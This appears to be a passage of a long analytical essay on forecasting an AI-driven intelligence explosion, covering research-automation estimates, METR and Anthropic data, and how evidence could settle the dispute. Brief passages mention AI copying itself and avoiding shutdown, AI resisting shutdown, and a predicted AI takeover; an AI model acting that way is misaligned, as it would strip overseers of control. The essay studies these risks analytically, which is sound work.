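Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. When Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. They then used data from OpenAI, where each year computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, those figures give an *r* of about 0.96. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought was more confident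 that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

Neither of Ho and Whitfill's measures is good. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting one company's staff and chips misses the academic research the company uses. The model is also being used far outside its intended setting, since Jones designed it for economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year.

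### What might hold the loop back

Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If two-thirds of research progress depends on computing power and the supply of chips stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective return falls to a third of its previous value. An *r* of 0.96 would become 0.32, and all their other estimates would fall below 1. The usual reply is that better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, but this doesn't help with some improvements to algorithms, which produce gains only in very large training runs.

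Experiments also take time, but the Jones model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it would allow a large enough group to make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents is a good way to solve many problems quickly but a poor way to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

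The need for real-world data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write millions of mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers it can check, but that many other jobs offer no such check. Optimists reply that automated researchers would soon find a learning method as efficient as a person's, after which AI would need only a little real-world data for each new job. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would not necessarily lead quickly to general superintelligence, which he thinks requires slow and expensive experience of the world.

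If Reed is right, the feedback loop in AI research could run fast with little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and write excellent code but progress slowly at messier work, in which case both long-run views would be partly right.

Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a training run has two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them free, the run costs half as much, but improving that process further saves nothing. To someone who measured only the first months, this spurt would look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

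Human judgement about which experiments to run, often called research taste, may also be a bottleneck, but a weakening one. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by Anthropic that compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

### Curves that agree early

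Even a strong loop may be hard to recognise at first. In the table, the first doubling of capability takes about four months on every path. Later doublings take the same time on the steady path, while each takes 10% less time than the one before on the accelerating path and 11% more on the fading path. With β equal to 1 and all research automated, these paths correspond to returns of 1 (steady), 1.15 (accelerating) and 0.85 (fading).

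| Time elapsed | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 1 year | 6.6-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 29-fold | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 3 years | 96-fold | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |

The accelerating path reaches infinity after 40 months. In practice, some limit would have to stop it before then, but the calculation shows how much can depend on a small difference in *r*.

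After a year, the accelerating path is only about 30% above the steady one, which is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, so a single measurement like this could not reveal a 30% gap.

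The gap between the two paths would take about 22 months to become as large as the distance from METR's central estimate to the top of its interval. The accelerating path would become vertical only 18 months after that. Measuring many models helps, because errors that affect all of them in the same way don't distort the trend. But METR has said that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On the steady path, estimates starting at 4 hours 49 minutes would pass that limit in seven months, long before anyone could tell the two paths apart.

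The timelines model behind *AI 2027* allowed for both steady and accelerating growth in time horizons, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last in the accelerating version. One reasonable argument for acceleration is that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so once AI has those skills its horizon might grow very quickly. But a forecast that assumes acceleration can depend more on that assumption than on the data. Suppose today's horizon is one hour. The steady curve reaches a working month in 30 months, and the accelerating one in 22. If today's horizon were really one second, 3,600 times shorter, the steady curve would reach a working month almost four years later, but the accelerating curve only 13 months later.

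The AI Futures Project now calls its reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. It says people strongly disagree about how much the trend should accelerate, and their views lead to vastly different forecasts. It also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone it wants to predict, an "automated coder" so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland had never fully trusted the earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while his own median was 2030.

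Changes in the measurements can also change the forecast. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because METR published a new version of its horizon estimates.

### Estimates of the speed-up

Several groups have therefore tried to measure AI's contribution to research directly. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its research work by how much of it AI does. The scale, developed by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning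 AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The index measures the share of work Claude leads, not the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, if people spend the time they save on checking. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

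Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving his own opinion, worked out what this might mean for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half has not become any faster, a standard economic model gives

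researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate hardly depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if researchers ask for programs they don't really need. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

Researchers' output is only one input to progress. Kwa used a formula that gives computing power 45% of the weight and labour 55%, so a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast overall. Doubling the overall speed would take a 3.5-fold increase in researchers' output. His estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview, that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress.

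Anthropic's staff had reported a higher figure in a survey, saying that AI made them about four times as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to distrust such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, raises the same concern and adds that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

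The newest evidence is less reassuring than Anthropic's statement in April. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as ruling out faster growth in training computing power as the cause and guessing that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. This matches Kwa's calculation, but both rely on Anthropic's data, and outsiders can't check METR's result because it used Anthropic's private index of capability. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* says Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

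### Estimates of the loop's strength

Whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself depends on how much extra research each further gain in AI produces. A doubled pace of research doesn't show that it can, because AI might double the pace by taking over the easier half of the work and then get stuck on the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. They estimate that a company must raise its software efficiency by about 15% to gain one point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also estimate that, in recent years, efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. A model that is one point better must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%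 to supply the extra effort needed for the next point.

They then compared this threshold with the record. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

That is below 15%, so on this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average since early 2025 could hide a recent increase.

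The result depends heavily on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth. If that estimate were used and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The other figures might need to change too, but researchers can't yet say with confidence which side of the threshold AI is on.

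In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Under their formula, Naam's range would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. Naam uses a different model, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement is about how useful AI already is to researchers, which people can measure now. Naam said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

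The loop's strength corresponds to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, and the loop becomes self-sustaining when its strength reaches 1. If the strength rises gradually, progress should visibly accelerate before that point. If a new method raised it from 0.3 to 1.2 at once, there would be no such warning.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters subtract 1 and extrapolate the remainder. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the remainder was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated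 coder in the first half of 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the same trend would take 44 months.

Extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that they were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

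### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that theory and historical statistics had little more to offer and that experiments were the best way to make progress. They proposed measuring how much of the improvement in AI software comes from better training data. If most of it does, a feedback loop that improves only algorithms would be weaker than the historical record suggests. They also proposed randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and counting the improvements each group finds. If groups with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. A third kind of experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

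Ho and Whitfill did not expect this to settle everything. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. A reader of their article doubted the whole approach and preferred to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper methods. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps. Kwa says METR has been unable to repeat its earlier kind of trial because programmers are reluctant to work without AI, but a company could give one group an older model and another a newer one. If the two models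 were five points apart on Epoch's index, a self-sustaining loop would require the newer one to double research output. At 9% per point, the newer model would raise output by only about half. A large trial could probably distinguish between these two effects.

Companies could provide some of the missing numbers without any experiment. Nobody outside them knows how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say how large the share had become.

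### Which readings would embarrass each view

People who expect gradual progress can explain a single doubling in the pace of research, but two successive doublings without faster growth in chips or staff would be much harder for them to explain. The AI Futures Project estimates that Epoch's index is currently rising by about 15 points a year. If scores for more than one company's models rose by 30 points in 2027 and 60 in 2028, Naam's estimate of the loop would be badly wrong. If those gains extended beyond mathematics and code, they would also contradict Narayanan's prediction that automating the tasks in cognitive jobs will not cause a discontinuity.

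Evidence could first count against the fast-takeoff view earlier, at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimates imply a coding uplift of roughly 10 by then, so his trend would have failed if careful trials found that uplift was still below 3. The view as a whole would be weakened more if AI led nearly all the research at a major company by the end of 2028 while the index still rose by 15 points a year, because research would have been automated without the acceleration the view predicts.

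In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. If a sceptic gave 10%, success would multiply the odds in Clark's favour by 6, and failure would multiply the odds in the sceptic's favour by 2.25. This is a much better test than the Olympiad bet, as long as both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a successor. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. If it doesn't happen, the odds will move towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15.

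Christiano's position has changed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's November estimate, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover would be fast by the test in Christiano's 2018 essay, because world output could not complete a four-year doubling before then. Mowshowitz thinks there is a little under a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

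Most of these dates assume that nobody slows the research down. The AI Futures Project now conditions its forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it had paused some of its training. After a long pause, an uneventful 2028 would be poor evidence against a fast takeoff. Researchers could still compare an older model with a newer one and measure how much extra research the improvement produced.

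## Why the searches stalled, and what near-term agreement implies for testing

The readings proposed for 2027 and 2028 would separate the two long-run views better than most questions tried before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most systematic earlier search, a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven people worried about AI worked for eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

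| Attempt | What people asked | How far forecasts differed | What limited the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008–2017 | Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world? | Neither gave a number | They judged events only afterwards |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Will world output double in four years before it doubles in one? | Almost opposite | The answer would come too late |
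| Their Olympiad bet, 2022 | Will AI win gold by 2025? | 8% and 16% | It tested timing in one field |
| Public wagers, 2022 and 2024 | Will AI reach a list of milestones by a set date? | Odds, but few probabilities | The milestones said little about abruptness |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 0.38% and 3%, but little difference on near-term indicators | Near-term forecasts overlapped |
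| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Which answers by 2030 would change minds about catastrophe? | 0.12% and 20% on catastrophe | One of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap |
| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | What do the two sides strongly disagree about in the next few years? | Only one side gave dates | Cautious wording, and explanations ready for either result |

### What got in the way

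In most of these attempts, both sides had much the same expectations for the next few years. The 2023 study produced about 250 ideas for questions, of which 33 received ten-minute forecasts and four received longer ones. Familiar topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many capabilities, were weak cruxes. One of the few strong questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Otherwise, the groups mostly found different questions informative. The worried participants would learn most from results in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by AI. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds.

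Other questions divide the two sides clearly but resolve too late. The four-year doubling is the obvious example, and research automation could have the same problem. Toner and colleagues ranked research tasks from engineering up through running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a laboratory's strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels and warned that evidence about them might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggested timing AI's progress from each level to the next as a partial solution.

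Disputes over terms are easier to prevent. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a forum user's wager with Michael Vassar, for which Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in advance to settle any disagreement. But an adjudicator can rule only on what happened, and people may have pictured different events when they made their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI and a sceptic could both answer 30%, though the first might imagine a system that defies a powerful government and the second a program that meets the definition on a technicality.

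Vassar also asked how winning such a bet could change people's views. It can do so only if the bet is about something that matters to the larger dispute. The Olympiad bet and the milestone lists fell short of that. Christiano did the next best thing by writing down beforehand how a gold medal would change his other forecasts.

The most serious obstacle is that some views can accommodate either result. Toner and colleagues found such views on both sides. Better questions can't fix this unless people also say in advance which explanations they will accept.

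### When two views agree until a date

If two views give the same probability to every possible course of events up to the end of 2028, the likelihood ratio will be 1 whatever happens by then. An observer who started at three to one in favour of one view will still be at three to one. The steady and accelerating paths of AI progress come close to such agreement in their first year.

The observer's opinion then depends entirely on what she believed beforehand. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what often happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents. Both are reasonable starting points, and two more years of ordinary AI progress would not show which is the better guide.

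But this kind of agreement is rarer than it looks, because it has to cover every combination of events. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that AI will reliably complete month-long programming projects by 2028, and a 50% chance that programmer employment will have fallen by a fifth by then. Their separate forecasts are identical. But one thinks jobs follow capabilities closely, so she gives 45% to both events happening, 45% to neither, and 5% to each happening alone. The other thinks the two are unrelated and gives 25% to each of the four combinations. If exactly one event happens, the odds shift towards the second person's view by a factor of five. If both or neither happen, they shift towards the first person's view by a factor of 1.8.

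Nobody has checked whether the two sides agree in this stricter sense. The joint statement in Asterisk mostly lists its forecasts one at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to lag far behind its capabilities, so forecasts about combinations are a natural place to look for disagreement.

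### Grue, auxiliary assumptions and research programmes

Nelson Goodman described a version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, the next one dug up after the date will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

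A gradualist could say that the fast-takeoff view resembles grue, because it predicts ordinary growth until some date and something very different afterwards. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms, such as "green", that people have often used in successful predictions. That standard initially favors the gradualist, since people have successfully extended economic trends many times and nobody has seen a takeoff. However, the fast-takeoff view includes a cause for the change, which is AI taking over AI research, while nothing about emeralds explains why the date in grue should matter.

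A long-run prediction is much easier to test early if it names a cause. An astronomer and someone who has never heard of eclipses will both predict ordinary daylight every day until an eclipse, so the ordinary days can't show which of them is right. But the astronomer's prediction of the eclipse rests on a theory of how the Moon moves, which anyone can check on the nights before.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses and that science has no crucial experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. A hypothesis predicts something only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, whereas the particle theory of light had implied the opposite. Duhem argued that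 this result counted against the theory's assumptions as a group, and that physicists might have changed one of them and kept the particles. He also warned that the wave theory was not the only alternative. Physicists now think light has properties of both waves and particles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls Duhem's problem holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well, as with green and grue. The dispute over AI has both problems. The two sides expect similar evidence for the next few years, and a side surprised by the evidence can blame an assumption rather than its long-run view. If AI research has not accelerated by 2029, for example, someone who expects a fast takeoff can point to pauses in training.

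Such an explanation may well be true, and two cases from astronomy show how to judge it. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where to look for it. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the Neptune calculations, proposed another unknown planet. Nobody found that one, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it.

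The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this kind of record the basis for judging science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his "methodology of scientific research programmes" as a radical revision of Karl Popper's test for what counts as science. A programme has a core that its supporters protect by adjusting the assumptions around it. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepts a new theory only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

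This gives an outsider a fair way to judge changes on either side. Narayanan's distinction between automating every task in a job and automating the job itself implies that companies will still need people after AI can do all the specified tasks. The distinction could look like an excuse, but if that prediction comes true, his programme will have progressed. Similarly, an AI forecaster who moves a date back because of a pause should be able to predict how fast progress will be once the pause ends.

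Lakatos did not specify how long someone may stay with a degenerating programme, so his method can't be used to decide when to give up. Assigning probabilities to views works better here because belief can fall gradually. Christiano made a similar point under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, writing that he didn't think worldviews "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

### How many questions it would take

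Two views rarely agree exactly, so an observer might hope to add up many small differences. Suppose one view gives an event probability *p* and the other gives it *q*. If the first view is right, the average number of bits that each such question provides in its favour is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When *p* is 60% and *q* is 55%, each question provides an average of 0.0073 bits of evidence. Moving from even odds to ten to one takes 3.3 bits, or about 450 questions. Even then, chance would leave the odds favouring the wrong view about one time in seven.

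| Forecasts under the two views | Questions needed if the first view is right | Questions needed if the second view is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 450 | 450 |
| 16% and 8%, as for the Olympiad | 67 | 82 |
| 25% and 1% | 4 | 10 |
| 80% and 20% | 3 | 3 |

A single question with forecasts of 25% and 1% should provide, on average, as much evidence as about 117 questions with forecasts of 60% and 55% if the first view is right, or about 47 if the second is right. The larger figure comes mostly from the chance that the event happens, which would multiply the odds in favor of the first view by 25.

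The questions also have to be independent. If forecasters' errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, even a very large set is worth no more than five independent questions. Most questions about AI in the next few years depend on the same chips, companies and training methods, so 450 independent ones probably don't exist. Searching for a few questions like those in the bottom two rows makes more sense.

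### Why an outsider can learn more than the participants

Suppose an event has a 25% chance under one view and a 1% chance under the other, and it happens. An undecided observer's confidence in the first view rises from 50% to 96%. Someone who was already 99.9% sure of that view gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an opponent who gave it 0.1% moves to 2.4%. All three have multiplied their odds by 25, but the two who started out nearly certain could truthfully report that the event hardly changed their minds.

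Participants' reactions are therefore a poor measure of how useful a question is to everyone else. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer would change the participants' beliefs, which helps explain the disagreement. Someone choosing questions for the public should look first at how far apart the two sides' probabilities are, and at whether those probabilities follow from the long-run views.

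Confident people can also work out in advance that they are unlikely to move far. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is a result that may or may not occur, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Someone's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, means that she can't expect the answer to move her belief in a known direction. For example, someone who is sure that next year's news will make her more worried about AI should already be more worried.

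Rosenberg and colleagues use the rule to explain why the sceptics expected their estimates to change so little. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think she is more than 10% likely to raise it above 1% later, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Even if she could learn for certain whether a catastrophe would happen, her estimate would change by only 0.2 percentage points on average. For someone who starts at 25%, the average change would be 37.5 points.

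They also describe a question that would be fairly useful to a worried participant. One answer, with a 20% chance, would cut her estimate from 25% to 6.2%, and the other, with an 80% chance, would raise it to 29.7%. The large but unlikely drop balances the small but likely rise, so the probability-weighted average is still 25%. She can therefore expect little change and still be open-minded. She would be closed-minded if she got the unlikely answer and didn't change her estimate.

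The rule also means that two people can expect a question to bring them closer together only if they disagree about how likely the answers are. Suppose both give a 20% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. A worried person would go from 25% to 40% if METR finds them and to 21.25% if it doesn't. A sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.4% or 0.025%. The gap between them would grow from 24.9 points to 39.6 or shrink to about 21.2, and the average of the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is still 24.9.

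The rule also applies to flexible explanations. If AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard in 2025 was evidence for slow progress, then AI using them well must be evidence against it. Under the same rule, forecasters should learn from repeated errors in the same direction. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest were still underestimating benchmark scores in its second year, although they had good reason to adjust their forecasts before those results arrived.

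### What people conclude from the agreement

Both views can still be scientific even if neither could be proved wrong soon, because predictions can be tested much later. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in 1758, and he died 16 years before it did. Both sides in the AI dispute have also named things that would count against their views, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with strong AGI.

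The complaint is stronger against claims with no date, number or way of checking them. Newton's theory was passing other tests while astronomers waited for the comet. Someone who says the outcome of AI is easier to predict than the path to it needs comparable success on other tests.

People also give credit to whichever view makes bolder claims about the near future. In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that their positions were asymmetric if his own view of AGI rested on beliefs that also produced near-term forecasts and Yudkowsky's did not. He was right that this made his view easier to check, but it did not make the view more likely to be true, and credit should wait for the results. Suppose a gradualist gives each of ten independent trends a 90% chance of staying smooth, and a critic gives each 70%. If all ten stay smooth, the odds shift towards the gradualist by a factor of about 12. If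 one breaks, they shift towards him by a factor of about 3. If two break, they shift slightly towards the critic. The gradualist's confident forecasts gain him more credit than hedged ones would if he is right, and lose him more if he is wrong.

A third conclusion is that successful shared forecasts confirm both views, but only relative to other views that considered the outcome less likely. Suppose both sides gave a 60% chance to AI reaching the top of most benchmarks by 2028, and someone who expected progress to stall gave it 10%. If it happens, the odds of each view against the stall view rise sixfold, while the odds between the two views stay the same. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* makes the general point that if theories are judged only by whether they imply the right observations, rivals that imply the same ones can't be told apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy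 quotes a 19th-century warning from John Stuart Mill that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account for all the known facts.

The remaining conclusion, that tests must move to mechanisms, conditional forecasts or later dates, is mostly right. But forecasts about combinations of near-term events should come first, because they take little effort and nobody has tried them properly.

The mechanisms behind a long-run view can be tested before its outcome is known. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, as the expanding-pie model predicts. They also suggest comparing the models that companies use internally with the ones they release, since a company that relies on AI for its own research may keep its best model to itself for longer.

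Conditional forecasts ask what will happen if something else happens first. A reader of the joint statement asked the *AI 2027* side whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60% to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 while people supplied the creative ideas. Both sides could forecast how fast progress would be in that case. Suppose they agree that the condition has a 30% chance of being met, but if it is met, one side expects a large acceleration with 80% probability and the other with 20%. On average, this question provides as much evidence as about 50 questions on which the sides forecast 60% and 55%. However, there is a 70% chance that the condition won't be met and the question will provide no evidence.

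Waiting for later dates is the slowest way to test the two views. Participants in the 2023 study estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Despite that gap, reaching 2045 without displacement would be fairly weak evidence for the sceptics. If the worried group gives displacement a 50% chance by then and the sceptics give it almost none, nearly 20 more years without it would only double the odds in favour of the sceptics' view.

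### When both sides are surprised

An event that neither side expected can still favour one of them, as Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo. But it also makes it more likely that both are wrong. Suppose an observer gives 45% to each of two views and 10% to something else being true. An event then happens that had a 2% chance under the first view, a 1% chance under the second and a 30% chance if something else is true. The observer should now consider the first view twice as likely as the second, but should give "something else" 69%.

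This is a practical concern because the same results have surprised opposing groups before. AI's benchmark scores did so after the 2022 tournament, and the mathematics results of October 2026 may have done so too. One candidate for "something else" is AI that improves quickly wherever a computer can check the answer and slowly everywhere else.

There may be other long-run views of AI that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives, which Lawrence Sklar raised in 1975 and Kyle Stanford revived in 2001, according to PhilPapers. An observer can't calculate the probability of an event under a theory nobody has proposed, but she can reserve some probability for such theories and treat a series of events that were unlikely under every existing theory as a reason to look for a new one.

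### What people can do without settling the dispute

Governments have to act before anyone knows which view is right, and some policies make sense under both. The joint statement says that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions. It supports independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although only one side thinks one is possible soon.

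In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this kind of common ground matters more than shared beliefs. They add that even relatively easy measures will be very hard to put into practice.

People can agree on precautions despite very different estimates of the danger because the possible loss is so large. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same response as a 25% chance. At the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, a measure that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than about 830 times as bad as the measure's downsides. At the worried group's 20%, it would only have to be more than five times as bad. Precautions with small downsides easily meet both thresholds. A long halt to AI development might meet only the second, so the dispute still matters for the most drastic measures. It also matters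 for choices where the two views imply opposite actions, such as whether to encourage open models.

Several groups have looked for policies of this kind. CFG's *AI preparedness* identifies 20 options for Europe that CFG expects to perform well in all five of its scenarios, which include competition between the United States and China, international cooperation and a market dominated by a few companies. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two broader aims: keeping people meaningfully in control of their lives alongside AI, and keeping rival countries stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to these aims, but the aims do not settle how much freedom or growth to give up to achieve them.

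*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that companies disclose how well AI can automate particular research tasks, how far they have automated their own research, and what has gone wrong in the process. People who expect gradual progress can support this as ordinary oversight, and those who expect a fast takeoff can support it as an early warning. The disclosures would also give outsiders some of the data they need to test the two views against each other.
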